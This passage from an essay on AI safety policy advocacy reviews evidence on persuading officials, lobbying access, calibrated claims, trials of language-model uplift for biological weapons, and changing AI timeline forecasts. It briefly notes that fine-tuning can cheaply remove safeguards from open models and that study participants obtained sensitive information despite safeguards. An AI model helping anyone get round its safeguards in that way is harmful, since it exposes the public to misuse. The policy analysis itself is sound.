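Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published these figures in November, so they don't cover the whole year. They also count meetings without measuring what came of them. Some imbalance is to be expected, because the law regulates companies and officials need to know whether companies can comply. But that doesn't explain why academics had only one of the 97 meetings, though much of the expertise about testing models was in universities. The imbalance extends beyond AI. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* found only three non-governmental organisations among the 20 groups that met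 the Commission most often.

It is harder to say what the companies gained. Early in 2023 the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating general-purpose systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. After a burst of lobbying, the Parliament settled on narrower duties for the underlying models. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to the lobbying, and the timing fits, but the French government also supported the companies because it wanted lighter rules to help its own AI industry. Later that year Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own suggested wording beside the three institutions' positions on the law. Few universities could produce such a document in time, even if they had the meetings.

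The group's later reports make similar complaints. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the final negotiations in December 2023 severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that the group and its partner LobbyControl found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" when the EU wrote its code of practice.

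Advising each newcomer to meet more officials won't fix this, because Google can spend more on meeting them. Scott and colleagues instead propose an open network that any researcher in a discipline can join. Go-betweens look for people who fit what an office has asked for, which is meant to stop a few well-connected experts from speaking for the whole field. The go-betweens still choose whom to put forward, so they hold some of the power they are trying to spread. But a researcher at an unknown university has a much better chance of being chosen by them than by an official who relies on existing contacts.

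People without access to officials can also use public pressure. A patient advocate who commented on Moss's interview described protests across Germany by people with long Covid and ME/CFS, a chronic illness that causes severe exhaustion. The advocate considered the protests crucial in winning a research programme of €50 million a year, and argued that quiet persuasion achieves little without them. This is a campaigner's view, but Moss's approach does depend on officials being willing to meet.

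### Capture and suspicion

Close relationships can lead to capture, in which officials come to see a problem as the people they deal with do, even without bribery. An official who hears about model testing from the same company every month will gradually learn what that company finds difficult, and may never hear what worries anyone else.

Researchers can be captured too. Someone whose access depends on one Senate office has a reason not to tell its staff that their bill won't work. Akash was surprised by how strongly the AI safety community in Washington discouraged him from saying plainly what he believed. He accepted that some people there would lose influence by being fully direct, but he later thought he should have said more to staffers about the danger of losing control of AI, which he had included in a longer list of threats.

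The best reply is that a useful relationship doesn't depend on agreement, as Moss's dealings with Corker showed. A staffer who hears only welcome news from a researcher can't tell whether the researcher is reliable or just agreeable. Researchers can also give bad news more easily if losing one contact wouldn't end their work, which is a reason to know people in both parties and in more than one office.

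Networks of advisers can attract suspicion even when nobody in them behaves badly. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices through Horizon. The foundation also supported groups that worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention from harms AI was already causing and towards licensing rules that might protect leading companies from competition.

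In the fellows' defence, outside funding is normal for this kind of work. Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s. Fellows work for the congressional office, which can ignore their advice, and without them many offices would rely more on briefings from companies. None of this shows that the fellows were neutral. The funding can also matter even if fellows don't hold their funder's views, because a foundation that pays for AI fellows but not housing fellows gives Congress more help with AI than with housing.

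Neither side has a comparison of offices with and without these fellows, so it is hard to say how much difference the fellows made. A fellow can at least make sure that colleagues know who pays the fellow's salary, and remind them when a bill would affect the funder's interests or a company the funder has ties to. Colleagues can then discount the advice if necessary, and are less likely to feel deceived if a reporter calls about the funding.

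## Can officials be persuaded by argument alone?

A staffer who knows and trusts a researcher may agree with the researcher's argument and still do nothing. Researchers tend to find this baffling, because a good argument is usually enough in their own field. If someone publishes a training method that reaches the same accuracy with half the computation, other laboratories try it, see that it works and switch to it without anyone having to lobby them.

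Advocates who lobby for AI safety laws give two reasons why policy ideas don't spread by argument alone. First, a new policy usually leaves somebody worse off. A company that has to delay a model for outside testing pays for the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it has a reason to oppose the rule however good the evidence is. Second, officials have very little time. In one rough estimate, a congressional staffer works 3,000 hours a year on six subjects, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, which leaves one hour a year for each proposal.

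Safety measures that cost money also spread slowly between AI companies, so technical work differs less from policy in this respect than it may appear. Segerie, the head of CeSIA, cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management. The best company scored 35%, but a company that copied every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%. Ideas seem to spread by themselves when the people who have to act on them also gain from them. A researcher who has always worked under those conditions can easily conclude that the argument alone persuaded people.

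It also helps to be clear about what persuading an official means, because there are at least four possible outcomes:

1. **Attention**: the official reads or hears the argument.
2. **Belief**: the official changes their mind about a fact, or about what a policy would do.
3. **Public support**: the official backs the proposal openly, for example by signing a statement or sponsoring an amendment.
4. **Adoption**: the government actually uses the proposal.

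Officials usually come to believe that a rule will work before they adopt it, but not always. A minister may adopt a rule because the prime minister wants it, without believing that it will work.

### Getting officials to read

Most emails from researchers go unread. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022), Purtle, Nelson and colleagues emailed 6,509 American state legislators in March 2021 about child abuse and its effects on mental health. Each email linked to a one-page brief and offered a conversation with the researcher. About 19% of the legislators' offices opened the first email and 3% clicked through to the brief. Only 16 offices, about one in 400, asked for the conversation. The true open and click rates are probably a little higher, because some email programs block tracking.

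To find out which kind of evidence gets more attention, Purtle and colleagues wrote three versions and randomly assigned each state to one. One gave national figures on abuse, another gave figures for the legislator's own state, and the third added an estimate of what abuse cost that state's public services. Offices opened the version with costs most often, at 22.8%, compared with 18.5% for the national figures and 14.9% for the state figures alone.

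The whole gain came from Democrats, who opened 28.4% of the emails about costs and 19.3% of those with national figures. Republicans opened about 17% of the cost emails and 18% of those with national figures. In earlier surveys, Republican legislators had valued economic evidence more than Democrats did, so officials' stated preferences may be a poor guide to which emails they will open.

The differences between versions are uncertain. States vary a good deal in how often their legislators open emails, and the gain is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for this. A subject line that mentions money may get an email opened, but no version led more people to click on the brief or ask for a conversation. Purtle and colleagues therefore advise putting the main message in the email itself.

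Persistence may help a little. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) emailed up to 75 short summaries to each of 3,034 state legislators on health committees during the first year of the Covid pandemic, and nothing to 1,016 others. The emails came from named researchers and covered subjects that legislative staff had been asking about. They led legislators to post more about research.

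The legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more posts about Covid that used the language of research. This sounds like a lot, but it means that the average rose from 1.36 posts to 1.59 over 16 months, and about 70% of all the legislators wrote no such posts. The posts also changed in kind. Those that used terms from data analysis rose by 67%, while those about producing or sharing new research fell by 69%. (The paper's abstract gives the fall as 31%, but the results report a ratio of 0.31.)

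Scott and colleagues counted about 200 phrases, such as "evidence-based", but didn't check whether the posts were accurate or measure what the legislators believed or how they voted. The more useful result for a researcher may be that each mailing led to about two real exchanges with an office, such as a question or an invitation to testify. That is a tiny share of the emails sent, but a conversation gives the researcher a chance to learn what the office needs.

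### Changing what officials believe

Officials who do pay attention can change their minds. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. The researchers then offered each official the result of a real evaluation from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. To test whether officials wanted the result, the researchers gave them tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for it. On average, officials gave up tickets worth about $36.

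Officials who saw a result moved roughly 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the study's. Someone who expected a gain of 10 points and read about a gain of 20 would end up at about 13. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though the difference was probably smaller than it should have been. About a quarter didn't change their estimate at all. The experiment measured these changes within minutes, so it can't show whether they lasted.

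Hjort and colleagues also found no tendency for officials to accept a result more readily when it confirmed what they already thought. They then looked for a second bias, described by Vivalt and Coville, two economists who studied how policymakers update their beliefs. Vivalt and Coville had argued that policymakers give good news about a policy more weight than bad news and so become too optimistic. The Brazilian officials showed no clear sign of this, but the estimate for large studies is imprecise, so the question is still open. It matters to AI researchers because much of their news is bad. If Vivalt and Coville are right, an official will respond less to evidence that a safety test fails than to equally strong evidence that it works.

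Danish councillors did much worse at interpreting evidence when it touched on something they cared about. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017), 954 of Denmark's 2,445 city councillors answered an online survey that included some invented figures. One question compared parents' satisfaction with two schools. At the first, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were dissatisfied, and at the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 were dissatisfied. The second school is better, with 84% of parents satisfied compared with 77%, but the first has more satisfied parents, so a reader has to work out the proportions to get the right answer.

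Some councillors saw the schools labelled "A" and "B". About three quarters of them chose correctly, and their politics made no difference. Others saw one school labelled public and the other private, a contentious issue in Danish local politics. Baekgaard and colleagues ran the same test with road maintenance. Across the two subjects, 84–98% of councillors chose correctly when the right answer suited their views, but only 38–61% did when it conflicted most with them. One of the four comparisons was not statistically significant.

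The councillors could evidently do the arithmetic, since most of them got it right for schools A and B. A councillor who likes public schools presumably looks no further after seeing that the public one has 107 satisfied parents, while one who dislikes that answer has a reason to check it.

Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to reduce the bias, so in another experiment they gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures that all pointed to the same answer. The extra rows didn't reduce the bias and may have increased it, though the evidence for an increase is weak because only one of four comparisons was statistically significant. Still, a researcher can't assume that showing a worried representative more charts of benchmark scores will be more persuasive.

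Ordinary Danes showed much the same bias, so politicians don't seem unusually prone to it. However, their bias may be harder to correct. A later study, *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians resisted correction more than the public did.

The Brazilians most likely did better because of the subject. A mayor in Brazil has little reason to care whether a preschool programme in Michigan raised test scores, while many Danish councillors have argued about private schools for years. The Brazilians also got each result as a single number, while the Danes had to calculate theirs. A researcher can make misreading less likely by giving an official the percentage instead of a table from which to calculate it. Finding out beforehand which conclusions the official would dislike can also help the researcher see where to be especially clear.

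Many factual questions about AI are still closer to the Brazilian case, because no party has adopted an answer. AI safety advocates tell a story about an influential policymaker who didn't know that fine-tuning a model (training it further to change its behaviour) takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to build it. People can therefore remove the safeguards from an openly released model with relatively little computing power. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restricting the open release of some models.

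The story is second-hand and doesn't identify the policymaker, so it is weak evidence. But it is believable, because the policymaker's earlier position seems to have depended on a factual mistake. The same fact would probably have been less persuasive to someone who supports open models because they distrust large companies.

Officials don't always mention the assumption their view depends on. One British parliamentarian, after hearing about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. A few examples of boards that failed to prevent a disaster might have answered this, but more evidence about the dangers wouldn't have. Researchers who are used to presenting a complete case may do better to stop early and ask why the official thinks the problem won't arise.

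### Getting officials to say so publicly

Some evidence suggests that information can also win open support. Scott and colleagues cite an earlier study in which legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it. The most detailed evidence about AI comes from ControlAI, a campaign group whose blunt approach AI safety advocates disagree about. It began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, including 93 from the two houses at Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

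These figures appear in an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. About three full-time advisers did the work, in more than 160 meetings. When they met a parliamentarian who didn't already support the campaign, they won a signature about 48.5% of the time. Emails were much less effective, as ControlAI's British subscribers sent parliamentarians over 10,000 of them and won an estimated five to ten signatures.

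The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. Much of their data came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their ties to the organisation are a reason to treat that conclusion with caution, although the list of signatories is public and easy to check.

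Parliamentarians who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and there was no control group, so the 48.5% doesn't measure how persuasive the argument is. The rate was about one in three as of May 2025, and it isn't clear why it rose. The advisers may have improved their pitch, AI may have become more alarming, or a longer list of colleagues' names may have made signing feel safer.

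ControlAI doesn't rely on argument alone in its meetings with parliamentarians. Its advisers like to begin with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They let the parliamentarian read the list of signatories. They also bring press articles and opinion polls. A parliamentarian has little reason to believe a stranger from a campaign group, but may well wonder why Nobel laureates and chief executives are worried. A researcher who used the same arguments without the names might be much less persuasive.

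Signing the statement also commits a parliamentarian to fairly little. It calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but doesn't specify what the regulation should contain, who should enforce it or what it should cost. Two people who sign it could still vote against each other on every clause of a bill. Most signatories couldn't get such a bill passed without the government's support anyway.

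ControlAI has had very little contact with ministers. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, the counts were 314 and zero. The comparison is uneven because companies concentrate on ministers, while ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of parliament. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office. But it wants the government to legislate, so it will eventually have to persuade the government itself.

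Some signatures have led to further action. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026, a group of MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the MP who drafted it with advice from ControlAI, supports the campaign, and at least two co-sponsors had signed the statement. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluation appeared in May.

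An older campaign shows how much more it can take to pass a law. In 2005, Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a law to cut Britain's greenhouse gas emissions. It persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which is also easy to do. It had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008. By then most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, while ControlAI had to start by explaining what superintelligence is. ControlAI's signatures are an impressive result for three people, but they resemble the early stages of that campaign more than its end.

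### From agreement to adoption

The best evidence that argument can change what a government does comes from a second experiment by Hjort and colleagues. At a convention for Brazilian mayors in 2016, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what the letters should say and described studies of how well they work, including one in Peru where a simple reminder had raised the share of people who paid by 10%. The mayors left with a short printed summary.

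Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of control-group municipalities used reminder letters. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points, to about 42%. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 20 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so 100 invitations led to about four more municipalities using the letters.

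Tax officials in the mayors' municipalities, who hadn't been at the convention, also ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters. The mayors had apparently passed the information on, perhaps by handing over the summary. This is a good reason to leave a short document behind after a meeting.

But conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The letters were cheap, nobody had an obvious reason to oppose them, and a mayor could introduce them without asking a legislature. An organisation that the mayors trusted hosted the session. A rule that makes AI companies pay for outside audits has none of these advantages, except possibly the trusted host. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a plain recommendation to send letters, without any evidence, would have worked just as well.

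Even cities that run their own experiments often don't act on the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities. In each trial, city staff tested a small change to a letter or email with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. For instance, a city might simplify a letter about unpaid traffic fines to see whether more people paid. The staff had helped design the change, and lawyers and managers had usually approved it before the trial began. Even so, the cities adopted the change after only 27% of the trials.

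| What differed between trials | Adoption rate | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change had a positive and statistically significant effect | 30% | 25% when the estimated effect was negative |
| The effect was in the largest third | 38% | 17% in the smallest third |
| The staff member who had worked on the trial was still there | 33% | 19% when that person had left |
| The city already sent the letter or email before the trial | 67% | 12% when the trial introduced a new one |

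How well a change worked made surprisingly little difference. But with only 73 trials, the gap between large and small effects is uncertain, so the evidence may matter more than it seems to here. The gap in the last row is far bigger, at 55 points. Researchers and people who run such trials had guessed it would be about 11 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to inertia. If a city already sends a letter every month, someone only has to change the wording, whereas with a new letter someone has to decide to send it again, find staff to do it and fit it into a routine. When cities failed to adopt a new letter, they nearly always sent nothing. Postage doesn't explain the gap, because emails showed the same pattern.

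The staff had not forgotten the results either. Years later, those who said they remembered them were right in 14 cases out of 15. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees ranked having their leaders make it a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. This suggests that a researcher who responds to inaction with a better study is often working on the wrong problem.

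The same pattern may explain part of the Brazilian result. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the session was more likely to persuade municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message. They acknowledge that another model could also explain the figures.

The lesson from the letters about traffic fines probably applies to AI regulation, despite the differences, because AI rules also need someone to carry them out. Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to an emergency office that already existed. A researcher who wants governments to collect new information about AI models should look for a form that companies already fill in, or an office that already receives reports, before asking for a new one. Finding an existing form or office takes a different skill from arguing that the information matters.

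### When officials have heard it before

An argument that worked in 2023 may not work now. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that safety advocates owed their early successes to unusual circumstances. Politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad to have an expert explain it. Advocates could include warnings in their explanation, and few people were offering a competing one. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister met prominent advocates, then set up what became the AI Security Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

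Leicht, writing after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, thinks those circumstances no longer exist. Politicians now believe they understand AI, and those who are wrong about this are frustrating to brief. They also no longer see the experts as neutral. An aide can find out in one search which side somebody took on California's SB 1047, and a Republican may then dismiss even an accurate statement from that person as something the other party wanted last year. Leicht thinks calling the same proposals "security" instead of "safety" won't help, because people will notice that the proposals haven't changed.

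A comment on Leicht's article compares this with the American debate over banning nuclear tests, in which scientists relied on their expertise to argue for a ban. Equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban would work, and the public came to see scientists in general as less objective. The same problem arises with AI, because a legislator who hears a famous researcher warn of disaster can easily find another who calls the warning absurd, and usually has no way to judge between them.

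Leicht's account fits Washington better than Westminster. In ControlAI's first 70 or so briefings, which ended a few months after the Paris summit, about four in five parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many were glad to be able to ask basic questions. Committee staff in Congress have had far more visitors. A researcher should therefore find out what an official already knows, since someone who knows the basics could find an introduction to AI slightly insulting.

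Leicht thinks a proposal needs another source of political support where expertise no longer settles the matter. Voters might care enough to make it a priority, a party might adopt it as its own, or it might require so little of either party that both can pass it quietly. When Leicht wrote, AI safety had none of these. Most voters said they supported regulation, but few ranked AI among their most important issues. The three frontier AI bills in Congress suggest that political interest has grown since then.

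Segerie, by contrast, concludes from his meetings with officials that advocates give up too soon. A researcher gets no credit for publishing a result that everyone knows, so repeating an argument feels like a waste of time. Segerie thinks policy works in almost the opposite way, because officials take a problem seriously when several people they respect raise it independently. He complains that funders see two groups with the same message as duplication. He says people have often told him that an institution was "already covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023.

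Segerie cites research on doorstep canvassing to show how little a single conversation achieves. Ten-minute conversations moved voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to take a voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. This is among the best results for any method of persuasion, and he expects even less from half an hour with a minister's chief of staff who has 20 other priorities. ControlAI's signatures suggest that he is too pessimistic about first meetings, though a signature may not reflect a deep change of mind.

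None of the experiments tests repetition directly. The 75 emails only slightly changed what state legislators posted, but one session at a convention seems to have changed policy in some Brazilian municipalities. Repetition is presumably more important when people have a reason to resist the message. Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the researchers behind the Danish study, take a similar view in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. They don't expect evidence to have much effect in the short term, but they believe it eventually changes political attitudes, because few politicians can keep their credibility while denying clear evidence for years.

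Repetition does little to persuade officials unless it comes from separate sources. Giving Danish councillors five rows of figures at once, for example, didn't help. If five organisations show a minister the same slides, the minister may reasonably treat them as one organisation. A security agency, a trade union and a university that reach the same conclusion for their own reasons are harder to dismiss. A researcher may therefore achieve more by explaining a finding to a trade union than by going back to the minister a third time.

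Events can also persuade officials when argument can't. Segerie thinks Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to alert officials to AI-assisted cyberattacks than every campaign group combined. Yet people in his meetings still asked whether it was just hype, and few went on to worry about losing control of AI. They seem to have drawn only the conclusion they were ready for. Earlier briefings can therefore matter even when they appear to achieve nothing, because an official who already understands a danger is more likely to recognise an example of it.

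### How far argument goes

Argument can produce belief more reliably than the other three outcomes, provided the official is listening and has no strong reason to prefer another answer. Getting the official to listen depends more on timing, contacts and a good subject line than on argument. Argument can also persuade officials to support a position publicly when doing so demands little of them, as the signatures ControlAI collected show, though famous names also helped there.

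Getting officials to adopt a policy is much harder than persuading them it is right. Argument seems to be enough only when the official it convinces can act alone, at little cost, through an existing office or routine. Unlike the Brazilian mayors, most AI policymakers are not in that position. A senator who accepts the case for outside audits still needs a committee chair's support, a budget and an answer to the companies that object.

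A researcher whose proposal has stalled should therefore first work out which outcome is missing. If staff haven't read the memo, the researcher could shorten it or send it when the subject next comes up. If they have read it and disagree, the researcher could ask which fact or value they disagree about. If they agree but won't say so, they may need allies who make it safer to speak. If they have already spoken in favour and nothing has happened, another briefing on the risks probably won't help. Someone needs to find out who would have to do the work and what is stopping that person.

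## How much certainty should a researcher claim?

Researchers should make calibrated claims, stated with a confidence that matches how often such claims prove true. If a researcher calls 20 claims 90% likely, about 18 of them should turn out to be true. When an official agrees with a researcher but still does nothing, the researcher may be tempted to repeat the case and sound surer of it. Short memos add to the temptation because caveats are the easiest thing to cut.

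### Three ways to claim too much

Researchers can overclaim by dropping the caveats from a finding. Suppose a small trial finds that a chatbot improves people's scores by 30%, with a margin of error that runs from a slight loss to a 70% gain. A memo that reports "a 30% improvement" has the right number, but the official who reads it can't tell that the chatbot may not help at all.

Researchers can also claim more than a test result supports. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 science questions on which people with doctorates score only 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have cited such scores as evidence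 of graduate-level scientific reasoning. That broader claim may be true, but establishing it would take other tests, such as open-ended questions.

The third way is to present a value judgment as a technical conclusion. The claim "This model is too dangerous to release" is partly a technical finding, because tests can show how much the model helps an attacker. But "too dangerous" also depends on how much the model's benefits are worth and who should bear the risk, and a machine-learning researcher has no special authority on either.

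The standard treatment of this problem is *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke. Pielke thinks an expert can legitimately act as an issue advocate, who presses for one option, or as an honest broker, who only sets out the options. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

The usual objection is that nobody can stay on one side of this line, because even an honest broker has to decide which options to list and which effects to measure. A briefing on openly released models might list a ban, a licence and no action but omit compulsory insurance, or count only possible deaths and ignore the value of open research. These choices may tilt the decision even if the broker doesn't want them to. Pielke's partial answer is that groups with varied views do this work better than individuals,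 but that doesn't help a fellow working alone in a Senate office.

That fellow can still separate the evidence from the recommendation by telling the staffer, "The trial suggests a modest effect. I would restrict the model anyway because I worry a lot about rare disasters, but someone who cares more about open research could reasonably disagree." The fellow is still taking a side, but the staffer can accept the evidence and reject the recommendation.

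### Biological weapons: the claims of 2023

In 2023 several researchers warned that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. The debate is useful to follow because the warnings came before the experiments.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (June 2023) describes an exercise in which three groups of non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The methods section calls it a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked without chatbots, so the exercise couldn't show whether they offered more than a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, from the same month, treats this as an open question and argues only that current or future models could be better teachers.

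Anthropic's chief executive gave senators a stronger warning in July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that the company had studied the problem with biosecurity experts for six months, and that models could already fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He gave no probability or data, but offered interested senators a private briefing.

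That autumn, in *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on openly released models and concluded that the citations gave an "illusion of evidence". The best ones led to statements by Anthropic based on data nobody outside the company could see, and the rest led to a single experiment without a control group. In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, freedomandutility (2023) agreed that policy papers made more confident claims than the research they cited, and asked for better experiments.

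Some of the people criticised replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. One pointed to a footnote in the policy paper in which its authors wrote that they did "not claim that existing models are already too risky". 1a3orn accepted that the post should have paid more attention to this, but answered that the paper discussed dangers from models of the indefinite future and then recommended action soon. An employee of SecureBio, which produced some of the cited research, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, but added that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. That may well be true, but officials can't weigh evidence that nobody will show them, and a researcher who misreads a secret example has fewer colleagues who can correct the mistake.

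The critics were right about existing models, judging by what anyone could check in November 2023. The classroom exercise was reasonable to publish with its caveats, and the problem began when others cited it as support for more than it could show. Amodei's description of current models was also careful. His forecast was less careful, because "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, and almost no later result could prove it wrong.

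### What the experiments found

The first controlled studies appeared in early 2024. RAND, a research organisation, had small teams plan an attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts' ratings of how workable the plans were did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students a series of questions about the process. On a 10-point accuracy scale, biologists with access to a model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but chance could explain both differences. Both studies measured what people could write down, which is only part of what an attacker would have to do.

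Anthropic's own trials in 2025 were more worrying. Novices who used its models did notably better at planning how to acquire a weapon, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier trials of this kind as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

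Two larger studies from February 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, working on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use the leading models, with some safeguards switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Four of the novices with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of those without (6.6%).

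Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, most of whom did a single task.

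| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| What they did | Physical laboratory work | Questions, design and coding problems |
| Main result | 5.2% completed it with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Tempting overclaim | "AI doesn't help novices" | "AI makes novices four times as dangerous" |

The overclaim about the laboratory trial leaves out how uncertain the result is. So few people in either group finished that the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with models also got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the likely benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to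 2.62. The strongest claim the trial supports is roughly that models of mid-2025 gave novices modest help at best.

The overclaim about the computer-based study exaggerates what a test result shows. Answering questions about a virus is much easier than making a virus. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching somebody.

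Later publications haven't settled the matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed. It cites an analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk, and suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do.

In November 2026, a developer published the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which covers a small trial of whether its new model helped a novice plan an attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The comparison helps show whether one more release adds to the danger, but not how dangerous both models are. The developer states that the result is not statistically significant, covers one pathogen and may not apply to others. Yet it also describes the result as evidence of a "slight observed relative safety advantage", which is more than a non-significant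 result can support, and an official who reads only that phrase will miss the caveats.

It is unclear whether Amodei's forecast was right. He predicted two to three years, which meant a date between July 2025 and July 2026. At the start of that period, models did not supply everything a novice needed in the laboratory. They have improved a great deal since, and no comparable trial seems to have tested novices with the models of 2026. The forecast also applied only if safeguards were missing, and Anthropic and others have added them. A sensible official in 2023 could have responded to the warning by funding a proper trial, and three years later that still looks better than imposing a ban or ignoring the warning.

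### Forecasts that keep moving

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people are even easier to overstate, because a single year is easy to quote. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a good case study because its members have published their estimates for years. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives dated estimates for its two lead forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Each date below is a median, meaning the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all mental work will arrive by then.

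| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither forecaster had been confident of any year, but several newspapers reported that the group had confidently predicted 2027 and was now backing down. The scenario followed the year they considered most likely, while their medians were later because both thought it could take much longer. The group admits that it had not displayed its medians very prominently, and a title with a year in it probably didn't help. Lifland discusses the trade-off in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario gives people something specific to examine, even if it is unlikely to happen exactly as written.

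Events then moved the estimates in the other direction. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their estimates slightly again and described "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

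On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave only a 50% chance that automated researchers of this kind would arrive before 2029.

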